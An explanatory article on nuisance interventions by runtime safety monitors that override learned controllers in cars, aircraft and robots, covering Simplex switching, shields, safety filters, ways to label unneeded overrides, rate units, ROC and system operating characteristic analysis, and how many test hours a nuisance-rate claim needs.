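# Nuisance interventions by runtime safety monitors that override learned control policies

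## How a monitor overrides a learned controller

A runtime safety monitor checks the actions of a program that controls a machine and takes over when it classifies the next action as unsafe. Engineers fit these monitors to aircraft, cars, drones and robot arms. Many of these machines now run on a learned controller, a program (often a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training data rather than explicit rules. When the monitor blocks, changes or replaces a command, engineers call this an intervention, or override. Some interventions prevent a crash, but nuisance interventions happen when no harm was coming, and they can cause harm themselves, as when a car brakes hard in front of following traffic.

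For example, a car might be driven by a learned policy (in machine learning, a rule that turns observations into actions). The policy takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs steering and acceleration commands several times a second. An independent emergency-braking monitor runs alongside it, with its own radar and a short program. The monitor has no information about routes, lanes or comfort. It measures the distance and closing speed to whatever lies ahead, and it can only apply the brakes fully.

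Safety engineers use several standard terms when discussing such a car. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the car approaching a stationary lorry too fast to brake in time. A demand is a situation that would lead to harm if the monitor did not intervene. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on electronic and software systems working correctly. A safety integrity level is a grade that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, and the general industrial standard IEC 61508 grades these levels from 1 to 4. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, tasks) in which the makers intend a system to work. For this car, it might be dry motorways in daylight.

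### Why engineers do not simply verify the controller

Verifying a controller means showing that it meets its requirements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles to doing this by mathematical proof for large neural networks, which are the networks' size and the difficulty of stating the requirement in terms of their inputs. For example, "avoid collisions" refers to objects and distances, but the network receives pixels, and nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. A good benchmark score doesn't verify the controller either, because it describes the model rather than the whole vehicle in unfamiliar conditions.

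The events that matter most are rare, which makes them hard to test for. Civil aviation classes a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a long tutorial on this type of monitor. Retraining also produces a new program, so the old evidence may no longer apply.

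A monitor avoids much of this because it has to enforce only a few safety constraints and can ignore the controller's other goals. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the monitor does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they change the controller. This raises the hope that a safety argument could rest on the monitor alone, a possibility that Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) examine formally in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The tutorial is more cautious and treats the monitor as an addition to some existing confidence in the controller, never a substitute for it.

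A monitor simple enough for engineers to check usually works with a rough model of the world, and to be safe that model has to err towards caution. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) states that if a mobile robot's monitor underestimates the set of states from which the robot can recover, it takes over too early and performance suffers.

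### One control cycle of the Simplex architecture

The classic way to pair a controller with a monitor is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to the late 1990s. It has a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a fully verified backup controller, and a decision module that monitors the system and switches between them. The backup can be very simple. On the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5g.

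A monitor has to distinguish between being safe now and being able to stay safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The state is admissible because the car has not hit anything, but no command can prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to intervene before the system leaves the recoverable region, which the car does well before it reaches the wall.

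The recoverable region has a simple formula when the backup only brakes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a small ground rover. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$, the braking distance is $v^2/(2a)$, and the state is recoverable if that distance is shorter than the gap to the nearest obstacle. The same formula works for the car. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), can brake at 8 m/s², receives a command every tenth of a second, and has a stationary object 27 m ahead. In this idealised case, the brakes act at once and the braking distance is 25 m.

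The policy first proposes a command, such as a mild acceleration of 2 m/s². Before the command reaches the wheels, the monitor predicts that one step later the car would be 2.01 m further on, with 24.99 m left to the object, and travelling at 20.2 m/s. The car needs 25.5 m to stop from that speed, so the command would take it out of the recoverable region. The switch therefore discards the command and applies the backup's full braking instead, and the car stops with 2 m to spare. If the object had been 28 m away, the same command would have left 25.99 m, enough to stop in, and the switch would have passed it unchanged.

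The test checks only whether the brakes could still stop the car. It does not account for the vehicle behind or for what the policy would have done next, so a policy that would have steered smoothly around the object triggers the same full braking as one that would have driven into it.

Real monitors need more margin than this arithmetic gives. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), safe switching requires, among other things, enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays. Jäger and colleagues first confirmed in simulation that a one-step prediction suffices when the robot moves exactly as the model assumes. They then used a more realistic simulator to find how much further ahead the monitor must look when the robot deviates from the model, and checked the result on a physical robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. Their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average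 and at most 4.13 milliseconds, which is less than a tenth of the control period.

Few machines have a recoverable region as simple as a braking distance. Engineers can calculate a region in advance and store it, which makes the check fast but, for complicated dynamics, tends to leave out many recoverable states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check whether it ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but its forecasts become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they run. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, extend this approach by checking the backup at runtime instead of requiring it to be verified in advance, so even a neural network can serve as the backup.

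A monitor's design must also specify when the learned controller regains control after an override. Phan and colleagues note that in traditional Simplex it never does, which is poorly suited to a car that has braked for a plastic bag on a motorway. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues distinguishes unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the trigger condition clears, from latched designs, which keep control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS is latched briefly, keeping control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. In the car, the choice of design can determine whether a mistaken trigger causes a brief jerk or a complete stop in a traffic lane.

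Returning control too soon makes the system switch back and forth between the learned controller and the backup. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) prevents this with a dwell time, a minimum period under the backup that is long enough for the robot to settle. Phan and colleagues offer two other rules. The monitor can simulate the learned controller some steps ahead and return control only if no new override would follow, or it can wait until the system is a set distance inside the switching boundary. Jäger and colleagues use a rule close to the second, requiring their robot to come well inside a certified inner region around its path before the learned controller resumes.

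### Switches, shields and safety filters

Simplex replaces the controller for a while. Other designs leave it in charge and act on single commands.

A shield restricts the controller to actions that a set of rules permits. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shields for policies that learn by trial, error and reward. They compute the shield beforehand from a coarse model of the surroundings and a safety specification in temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds"). The shield can sit in front of the policy and give it a list of safe actions, or sit behind it and replace any unsafe action it chooses. In the car at 27 m, a shield over the commands "accelerate", "hold speed" and "brake" would remove "accelerate" and let the policy choose between the other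 two.

Alshiekh and colleagues promise minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. But this depends on the coarse model, which they require to be conservative, so the shield may still forbid an action that would have been safe on the real road.

A safety filter changes the command as little as possible. (Some authors, Hobbs and colleagues among them, use the term more broadly and include switches.) In words, it minimises the distance between the proposed and the executed command, subject to the system staying in a safe set:

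$$u_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{\text{next}}(u) \in S$$

Here $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the command the policy proposes, $u_{\text{exec}}$ is the command the machine carries out, $x_{\text{next}}(u)$ is the predicted next state under command $u$, and $S$ is the safe set. If the proposed command already satisfies the condition, the monitor lets it through unchanged.

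When the car is 27 m from the object, the filter reduces its acceleration from 2 m/s² to zero, a far gentler intervention than the switch makes. One cycle later the car is 25 m away, still at 20 m/s, and only full braking satisfies the condition, so the filter has delayed the hard stop by a tenth of a second. To get a gentle intervention, engineers add a control barrier function, a condition that limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. In a common version, the maximum rate at which the margin may shrink is proportional to the margin that remains. The car then starts to slow earlier and more gently. It also tends to depart from the policy's commands more often but by less each time, which complicates any count of interventions.

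It is less certain than the formula suggests that filters are smoother than switches in practice. Hobbs and colleagues attribute chatter, the rapid alternation of commands near the boundary, to switching designs and say that optimisation-based filters avoid it. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a weakness of the filters, because small fluctuations in the state can turn the constraint on and off. The disagreement may come partly from different assumptions. The tutorial's basic filter assumes a known state and an exact model, and a car's radar provides neither.

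A filter's formula can also have no solution. If a child steps out 10 m ahead of the car, for example, no command keeps the car in the safe set. According to *FAITH* (2026), the calculation does not define a least-harm action in that case, so the designer has to supply a fallback. For the car, this would again be full braking.

A monitor using any of these designs can keep the system safe but stop it from completing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a robot arm whose learned policy, left alone, spills the contents of a bag. A least-restrictive filter, which leaves the policy alone until the system reaches the safety boundary and then takes over, prevents the spill but also prevents the arm from lifting the bag.

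### Automatic emergency braking as a comparison

Many ordinary cars already have a monitor much like the one in the example. Automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead with radar or cameras and applies the brakes when a collision looks imminent and the driver has not done enough to avoid it. This system overrides a human driver instead of a learned policy, but control engineers treat the two cases alike. Hobbs and colleagues allow the primary controller to be a person or a program, and Auto GCAS overrides a pilot. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) present a type of filter for both learned controllers and humans, and demonstrate it on a driver-assistance task. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies the same body of theory to a filter that corrects a racing driver as little as possible.

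The record of emergency braking is therefore relevant evidence. It comes from public roads, with real radar reflections and real traffic behind the braking car, and the driver of a following car has the same short time to react whether a person or a neural network was driving the car in front.

The comparison with human drivers is much weaker for how often interventions happen, because that depends on the controller as well as the monitor. In an extreme case, Phan and colleagues trained neural networks in simulation to balance an inverted pendulum and tested them from the same 1,000 random starting states. Networks trained with the backup's actions substituted for their own unsafe ones produced an unrecoverable command in every test run, while networks penalized for unsafe commands produced none. The same monitor would therefore have intervened in every run with the first group and never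 with the second. Balancing a pendulum is very different from driving on a motorway, but the result is reason enough not to apply human drivers' intervention rate per kilometre to a learned policy that brakes later, follows closer or passes parked cars with less room.

The two systems also differ because an ordinary car has a driver who remains responsible. Its maker can therefore set the automatic brakes to act late and leave doubtful cases to the driver. A monitor over a driverless policy has no such backup. If it must catch more of the situations that require intervention, it will probably have to act on weaker evidence, and a nuisance intervention rate from cars with drivers could then underestimate the monitor's rate.

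Drivers can often cancel an emergency stop by steering or pressing the accelerator, but a learned policy normally cannot. The guarantee that Wan and colleagues prove depends on this restriction, because it assumes that the controller can reach the actuators only through the monitor. When the car brakes for a shadow, such a policy cannot release the brakes even if it classified the shadow correctly.

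## What counts as a nuisance intervention

A car may brake hard on an empty road because its radar has broken, or because its working radar picked up a metal drain cover. Passengers cannot tell the difference, but an engineer would replace a part in the first case and redesign the monitor in the second. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular on cockpit warnings, makes the same distinction for alerts. It defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed, but the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the particular condition.

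The circular gives a different remedy for each. If a failed alerting system makes it hard to fly safely, the crew must have a way to silence the alert. For unnecessary alerts, designers add logic that suppresses them when they make no sense. For example, a crew that plans to land with an unusual flap setting should be able to inhibit the landing-configuration alert beforehand.

Nuisance alerts can also increase without any change to the equipment. This happened with TCAS, an airborne system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. When authorities reduced the vertical spacing between aircraft at high altitude, aircraft that were properly separated under the new rules still met the old criteria for a threat. According to the *ACAS Safety Letter*, a bulletin for aircraft operators, version 6.04a produced more nuisance alerts under the reduced spacing, and operators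 were advised to move to version 7.0.

A nuisance intervention is one that was not needed to prevent harm, whether or not a fault caused it. It is a spurious trip (a term close to "spurious activation" in the process industries) if a failed part caused it, and a nuisance intervention without a fault if every part worked as designed. "Nuisance" is broader here than in the FAA's definition, which excludes failures.

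The two causes are sometimes hard to tell apart. In its instructions for airport surface radar, the FAA attributes the "false targets" that appear in heavy rain to the sensitivity the radar needs, so nothing has broken. The FAA also instructs controllers to treat an alert of unknown origin as false and to notify the technicians. This rule is sensible for maintenance but would inflate a count of spurious trips. The distinction is even harder to make for monitors that use a neural network to detect objects. If the network detects a pedestrian where there is only a poster, no part has failed, and the braking counts as an intervention without a fault. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, calls such a limit a functional insufficiency.

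### What would have happened otherwise

Calling an override "not needed" is a claim about what would have happened if the monitor had not acted, and a recording of the override cannot show whether that claim is true. If the car brakes and hits nothing, the braking may have prevented a crash, or there may have been no crash to prevent.

Yang (2003), in *Development of a Performance-based Approach for Collision Avoidance and Mitigation*, makes the comparison explicit for a system that warns drivers of rear-end collisions. From each state $x$, a model predicts one trajectory with the alert and one without it. Both are uncertain, so the definitions use probabilities:

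$$P(\text{unnecessary alert}) = 1 - P(\text{collision} \mid x, \text{no alert})$$

$$P(\text{successful alert}) = 1 - P(\text{collision} \mid x, \text{alert})$$

Suppose 30% of possible futures end in a collision without the alert and 2% with it. The alert is then unnecessary with probability 0.7 and successful with probability 0.98. Both probabilities can be high when the alert comes early. Yang prefers "unnecessary alert" to the older "false alarm". The newer term also fits overrides better, because an override can be unnecessary even when the measurement behind it is accurate.

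An intervention can be unneeded in hindsight and still have been the right decision. Carpenter and Kuchar, in *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, use a rule that issues an alert when the probability of a collision exceeds an acceptable level. If a car's monitor followed such a rule with a threshold of 10%, about nine in ten of the interventions made at the threshold would turn out unneeded, although each was correct under the rule. A high share of nuisance interventions therefore does not by itself show that a monitor is badly designed.

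The claim also depends on which harm the monitor is meant to prevent. Short-term conflict alert (STCA) is a ground system that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are getting too close. EUROCONTROL's *Model-based performance evaluation of STCA operations* (2010) compared configurations meant mainly to prevent collisions with others meant to protect the required separation as well. Their alert rates were comparable in the most severe encounters but differed by a factor of up to 100 in less severe ones. If two aircraft would have passed too close without colliding, an alert is needed only if the system is meant to protect separation. For a car, someone has to decide whether harm means a collision, an injury or merely an unsafe gap, and how many seconds to look ahead when judging what would have happened without the intervention.

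### Four ways to label an event

The simplest way to judge whether an override was a nuisance is to check whether the object that triggered it was really there. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, label a camera system's output as a misperception whenever it differs from the human annotation, and treat whether a misperception leads to a hazard as a separate question. They are right to separate the two, because many errors are harmless, such as failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement, an example from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Checking only the object's label misclassifies overrides in both directions. It counts braking for a real pedestrian as needed even if their path would never have crossed the car's, and it may count braking for a "car" that was really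 a fallen tree as an error even though it prevented a crash.

The method closest to the definition is to replay the event in simulation with the monitor switched off. Engineers restore the state just before the override, let the policy's command through and see what happens. This is easier in one respect with a learned policy than with a human driver, because the policy can run inside the simulation. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, needed a probabilistic model of human response to estimate unnecessary alerts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, use replay for simulated robot arms, after checking that a restored state reproduces the original run.

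An event from a public road is harder to replay because engineers have to rebuild the scene from sensor logs. Guerin and colleagues note that for most practical problems nobody can model the system and its environment exactly, so the true consequences of a prediction are almost impossible to compute. Other people are the main difficulty. A pedestrian in the recording moved as they did partly because the car braked, so a replay that removes the braking but copies the pedestrian's path shows them reacting to something that didn't happen. Repeated replays may also give different results. If three runs in ten end in a collision, the engineers must either choose a cut-off or count the event as 0.7 of a nuisance intervention.

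Human experts can judge events that no simulator reproduces well. According to its *Final Project Report*, one European air-traffic project ran real radar data through a prototype warning system and had experts classify the resulting alerts. A less laborious method is to infer whether an alert was necessary from what people did at the time. *Nuisance Alerts in Operational ATC Environments* (2008) used the duration of alerts and the share and timing of controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres and 44% in terminal facilities were unnecessary. This evidence is indirect, because a controller may ignore an alert when the conflict is already in hand, or respond to a harmless one out of caution. A driverless car provides no such response to measure. Reviewers can judge from its recordings what a careful driver would have done, but they have little basis for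 judging how the policy would have acted.

Engineers can also judge an intervention against a formal safe set, such as the backup controller's recoverable region. The intervention counts as needed if the policy's command would have taken the car out of that set. This check is fast and gives the same answer every time. But if it uses the monitor's own set and measurements, the nuisance rate is zero by construction, so the reference set has to come from a better model or better data.

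Even a good reference set shows only whether the backup can still guarantee safety. An override can therefore count as necessary when the policy might still have steered clear. The opposite error, counting a necessary override as a nuisance, occurs when the model is too optimistic. If the model assumes a dry road, on which a car travelling at 20 m/s can stop in 25 m, an override 30 m from an obstacle looks early. On a damp road that allows braking at only 7 m/s², the car needs 28.6 m to stop, so waiting another tenth of a second would have left it too little room, at 28 m.

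Replay is probably the best main method for a learned policy because it is the only one that tests what the policy would have done. The other three are most useful as checks on replay, since a disagreement with it is often a sign of a badly reconstructed scene or a wrong assumption about the road.

### Hard cases

A monitor can make a nuisance intervention without a fault. Suppose it brakes a car hard because a plastic bag drifts across the lane. The sensors detected a real object, but driving over it would have hurt nobody. Calling this a nuisance intervention assumes that the policy would have driven straight on. If the policy would have swerved into a lorry in the next lane, the override was needed, even though the bag was harmless.

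A pedestrian walks briskly towards the kerb, the car brakes, and the pedestrian stops. The braking was unneeded if the pedestrian would have stopped anyway, but they may have stopped because they saw or heard the car brake, and it is impossible to tell which from a recording. Yang's probabilities suit this case better than a yes-or-no label. If one in five such pedestrians would have stepped out and been hit had the car not braked, each braking event counts as 0.8 of a nuisance intervention, and the sum over many events is the expected number of nuisance interventions.

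Suppose the car is 27 m from a parked lorry and the monitor brakes, correctly by its conservative model, just as the policy was about to steer around the lorry. Under the counterfactual definition this is a nuisance intervention because the braking was unneeded, even though the monitor did what its designers intended. The monitor exists because nobody has verified the policy, but labelling a past event does not require trusting the policy in future ones, so the label can apply even though the policy never completed the manoeuvre. The label depends on the policy, so after retraining the same braking at the same spot could become necessary.

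Some interventions are needed but excessive. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a queue 50 m ahead and the policy would not have slowed down, steady braking at 4 m/s² is just enough. Full braking at 8 m/s² also prevents the collision but gives the driver behind less time to react. The override was needed because doing nothing would have caused a collision, but it braked twice as hard as the gentlest action that would have worked. The FAA's definition covers alerts that are "inappropriate" as well as unnecessary, and an equivalent for overrides could include this event. It seems clearer to record it separately as an excessive intervention, because the remedy is to respond more gently or later, rather than to leave the policy alone. An override that comes several seconds too early is also excessive if the policy would never have reacted, but it is a nuisance if the policy would have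 braked by itself a second later.

A safety filter that changes a steering command by one per cent has, strictly speaking, intervened. At ten commands a second, a filter that slightly alters one command in twenty would register 1,800 interventions an hour, none of which a passenger would notice. Engineers can set a minimum size for changes that count and group consecutive changes into one event. Judging the whole episode is safer than applying the minimum to each change, which would exclude a long run of tiny corrections that together keep a car in its lane.

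A monitor can also be right by luck. For example, it might brake for the shadow of a bridge when there is a stalled car just beyond that it has not detected. The override prevents a collision, so it is not a nuisance intervention. It is still poor evidence that the monitor works, because the monitor would brake for the same shadow on an empty road and might miss the same car in full sunlight. If a broken sensor had triggered the braking, it would be a false alert under the FAA's terms, which classify that case by its cause, but it would not be a spurious trip, which must be unneeded. A log should therefore record what caused an intervention separately from whether it was needed.

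### One log, several counts

The ten events below, all from one car, are invented for illustration. N marks each event that a method labels as a nuisance intervention. The object check tests whether anything was present where the monitor reported an object. The replay uses the recorded movements of other road users. The experts judge whether a careful driver would have accepted the override. The safe set is computed as if every object were solid and the road were dry.

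| | Event | Object check | Replay | Experts | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brakes for a shadow on an empty road | N | N | N | N |
| 2 | Brakes on an empty road because a radar has failed | N | N | N | N |
| 3 | Brakes for a plastic bag | – | N | N | – |
| 4 | Brakes for a pedestrian who then stops at the kerb | – | N | – | – |
| 5 | Brakes for a parked lorry that the policy would have steered around | – | N | – | – |
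| 6 | Brakes fully, two seconds early, for a queue the policy would have hit | – | – | – | N |
| 7 | Changes steering by one per cent near the lane edge; the policy would have corrected itself | N | N | – | – |
| 8 | Brakes for a shadow with an undetected stalled car beyond it | N | – | – | – |
| 9 | Brakes for a child whom the policy would have hit | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | Brakes just in time on a wet road for a car the policy would have hit | – | – | – | N |
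| | **Nuisance interventions** | **4** | **6** | **3** | **4** |

The number of nuisance interventions ranges from three to six. The object check and the safe set each give four, but have only events 1 and 2 in common. A maintenance log that lists only failed parts would contain just one, event 2. The replay count falls from six to five if the engineers ignore very small steering changes, and rises to seven if they include those changes and also count the excessive braking in event 6.

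Engineers can leave the choice of definition open if they store, for each override, the command the monitor rejected, the reading that triggered it, the size and duration of the change, and the sensor recordings from before and after. If they log only a yes-or-no label, they can't recount nuisance interventions under another definition.

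## How a nuisance rate is stated and how much testing it takes to show one

A nuisance rate is the number of nuisance interventions per time step, episode (a single trip or test run), demand, hour or kilometre. The same performance can look very different depending on the unit. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it intervenes wrongly in one safe step in a million, it produces 0.036 nuisance interventions an hour, or one in about 28 hours. For someone who drives an hour a day, that is roughly one a month.

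The table gives the same monitor's rate in each unit.

| Denominator | Nuisance interventions | Needed for the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
| Hour | 0.036, or 1 in 28 hours | Decisions per second (10) |
| Kilometre | 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 km | Average speed (72 km/h) |
| Episode | 0.018, or 1 in 56 trips | Length of a trip (half an hour) |
| Demand | 360 for each demand | Frequency of demands (one in 10,000 hours) |

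If the car moves from the motorway to city streets and its average speed halves to 36 km/h, its nuisance rate per kilometre doubles, although the monitor makes as many errors per hour as before. Hours are the natural unit for errors caused by random sensor noise, and kilometres for errors caused by objects along the road, such as drain covers. Demands, the situations that require an intervention, are the right unit for missed interventions, because a monitor can miss an intervention only when one is required.

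Studies often mix these units. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a separate braking monitor that used lidar (a laser scanner). It gives crashes per kilometre but false alarms per safe time step, so the two rates can't be compared directly. With the most trained network in normal traffic, the false-alarm rate was 0.006. The simulation ran at ten steps a second, so this means about 216 alarmed steps an hour. If the car averaged 30 km/h, that would be about seven per kilometre, compared with the 0.29 crashes per kilometre that the network caused without the monitor.

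### When alarms cluster

The conversion from steps to hours treats every alarmed step as a separate intervention, but a drain cover that triggers a false radar alarm in one step will probably trigger another in the next. If false alarms come in runs of ten steps, a rate of one in a million steps produces 0.0036 braking events an hour, or one about every 278 hours, each lasting a second. The simple conversion overstates the number of events tenfold. Engineers can avoid this by grouping consecutive alarms into one event before they count.

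Grouping does not help when alarms cluster by place or weather. Suppose nearly all of a fleet's false alarms happen under one type of steel bridge. The fleet may average one in 28 hours, but a commuter who drives under such a bridge twice a day could experience ten a week, while most other passengers never experience any. A test route without such a bridge would produce few or no false alarms, however long the test ran. Separate rates for each type of road and weather in the operational design domain are more informative than one average. A per-step rate that designers chose as a target is even weaker evidence than the average, since the rate in use can differ from it.

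### Why most interventions can be unneeded

Real demands are rare for a competent controller, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more nuisance interventions than needed ones. If $d$ is the number of demands per hour, $c$ the share of demands the monitor catches and $n$ the nuisance rate per hour, then

$$\text{share of interventions that are needed} = \frac{d\,c}{d\,c + n}$$

Suppose the monitor in the table catches 99% of demands, and a demand occurs once in 10,000 hours. The share of its interventions that are needed is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.036), or about 0.27%. Over 10,000 hours the monitor intervenes about 361 times, and one of those interventions is needed. The share is this low, even though almost every decision the monitor makes is correct, because it makes 360 million decisions in safe situations for each demand. For half of its interventions to be needed, its false-alarm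 rate would have to fall to about one in 364 million steps.

This low share depends on the controller as well as the monitor, so it does not by itself prove that the monitor is bad. If retraining makes the policy cause demands a tenth as often, the share falls to about 0.027%, although the monitor has not changed and the car has become safer. The safety case also has to take into account the consequences of each intervention, because preventing one fatal crash might justify 360 brief, gentle slowdowns but not 360 emergency stops in dense traffic.

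A low share does more damage when the monitor only warns a person. Winder and Kuchar (2004) note in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* that repeated nuisance alerts can make operators mistrust a system and become less likely to follow it. A learned policy cannot ignore an override, but the people who run the fleet may still switch the monitor off.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

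A monitor's designers can usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold at which it acts, but the monitor will then miss more demands. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a method that came from radar. The Space Weather Prediction Center's *ROC (Receiver Operating Characteristic) curves* defines the vertical axis as the hit rate, the share of real events with a warning, and the horizontal axis as the false-alarm rate, the share of non-events with a warning. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and a useful detector's curve lies above the diagonal.

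Suppose the monitor computes a danger score whose random errors follow a bell curve of the same width in safe and unsafe situations, and that each demand gives it one chance to act. For the monitor to catch 99% of demands with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the average scores in the two situations must be about 7.1 standard deviations apart. If the designers raise the threshold until the monitor catches only 90%, the false-alarm rate falls by a factor of about 300. The share of interventions that are needed rises from 0.27% to about 43%, but the monitor misses ten times as many demands.

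Real errors rarely follow a bell curve so far from the average, because a shadow or a drain cover can produce a very high score. The gain from a higher threshold could therefore be much smaller than in this example. The example still shows that a monitor can have a higher share of needed interventions because it misses more demands. A fairer test is whether another monitor catches as many demands with fewer false alarms.

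The ROC curve does not show how often demands occur. *Conditional probabilities, relative operating characteristics, and relative operating levels*, a 1999 article on forecast warnings, points out that users receive a warning before they know the outcome, so knowing how likely the event is after a warning is also valuable. For an override, that probability is the share calculated above.

### Kuchar's system operating characteristic

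An ROC curve measures whether alarms are accurate, but not whether they come too late or whether an inaccurate one causes a crash. In the MIT lecture slides *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, Hansman considers the simple curve valid for well-defined internal conditions, such as low oil pressure or an engine fire. For threats outside the vehicle, such as traffic and terrain, the outcome also depends on how the vehicle moves and how people respond. Hansman recommends James Kuchar's method, which accounts for the whole system.

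Kuchar developed the approach in the 1990s in his MIT thesis, *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems*. Its main tool is the system operating characteristic (SOC), a plot of Yang's two probabilities. The horizontal axis is the probability that an alert is unnecessary (no collision would occur without it), and the vertical axis is the probability that it is successful (no collision occurs with it). For a monitor that overrides a controller, "alert" means the override and everything that follows from it.

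A car approaching a stationary queue traces a path across this plot. Far from the queue, braking would almost certainly succeed, but the policy would probably brake by itself, so the car's point is near the upper right corner. If the policy still does not brake as the gap closes, a crash becomes more likely and the point moves left. Once the gap is too short to stop in, the point falls towards the lower left corner, where the car crashes with or without the override. The ideal place to intervene is the upper left corner, where a crash is certain without the override and impossible with it.

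On the diagonal, a collision is equally likely with and without the intervention. Winder and Kuchar conclude that alerts should, at a minimum, occur above this line, because below it they cause more collisions than they prevent.

Suppose the car's monitor is about to brake for a shadow, and there is a 0.1% chance of a collision if it does nothing. If a van is following closely and full braking has a 1% chance of causing a rear-end crash, the point is at 0.999 on the horizontal axis and 0.99 on the vertical axis, below the diagonal. On an empty road, where braking has a 0.01% chance of causing a crash, the vertical value is 0.9999 and the point is above the diagonal. An ROC curve would count both events equally, as false alarms.

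The comparison works only if the analysis counts every kind of crash that the intervention might cause. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, warn against defining the hazard as only one type of accident. They give the example of an aircraft that avoids another but flies into the ground. For the car, an analysis limited to frontal collisions would make early full braking look almost risk-free.

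The choice of backup manoeuvre can also change the result, even with the same alarm logic. *Performance Evaluation of Evasion Maneuvers for Parallel Approach Collision Avoidance* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) used SOC curves to compare two ways for an aircraft to escape from another that strays towards it during landing. Climbing straight ahead was a poor substitute for a climbing turn. A car's designers could use the same method to compare full braking with gentler braking or a lane change.

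Hansman's slides apply the method to a car with a simple rule for when to alert:

$$t_{\text{alert}} = \frac{r - d}{v}$$

Here $r$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d$ the total stopping distance, including the distance covered during the response delay, and $v$ the speed. At $t_{\text{alert}} = 0$, any further delay makes a crash unavoidable. For a car travelling at 20 m/s that needs 25 m to stop, with no response delay, $t_{\text{alert}}$ is 0.1 seconds at 27 m from the obstacle and 2 seconds at 65 m. Intervening at 65 m leaves more room for error but is more likely to be unnecessary, since the policy still has two seconds to start braking.

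Kuchar analysed rear-end collision alerts for human drivers and found that uncertainty about the driver's reaction time limited performance most, while the expected sensor errors made little difference. Automatic braking removes that reaction time, so a monitor could wait longer before acting. Its performance would then probably depend more on sensor errors, road grip and uncertainty about what the policy would have done.

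Some monitors are designed around a minimum chance of success, and their nuisance rate follows from that choice. For example, Carpenter and Kuchar's rule for parallel approaches sets the acceptable probability of a collision during the escape manoeuvre at 0.001. According to Winder and Kuchar's paper on alerting philosophies, such a rule does not directly control false alarms, because a vehicle's escape route can shrink when it is not heading for a crash. The same is true of simplex monitors that intervene at the edge of the recoverable region. Their designers can calculate when the backup will work, but they have to find the nuisance rate by simulation or testing.

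### How many hours of testing a claim needs

If nuisance interventions occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an event-free test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, a company needs about 300,000 hours without a nuisance intervention to support a claim of fewer than one in 100,000 hours. One car driving day and night would take 34 years, and 100 cars driving ten hours a day would take 300 days. At 72 km/h, the total distance is 21.6 million km.

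A monitor that only just meets the claim, with a true rate of one in 100,000 hours, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 300,000 hours without an event. A monitor ten times better has a 74% chance. If one event does occur, the company can still support the claim by continuing to about 474,000 hours in total, provided it planned for this before the test. It must not discard the hours before the event and start again, because with enough attempts even a poor monitor will eventually have a long run without an event.

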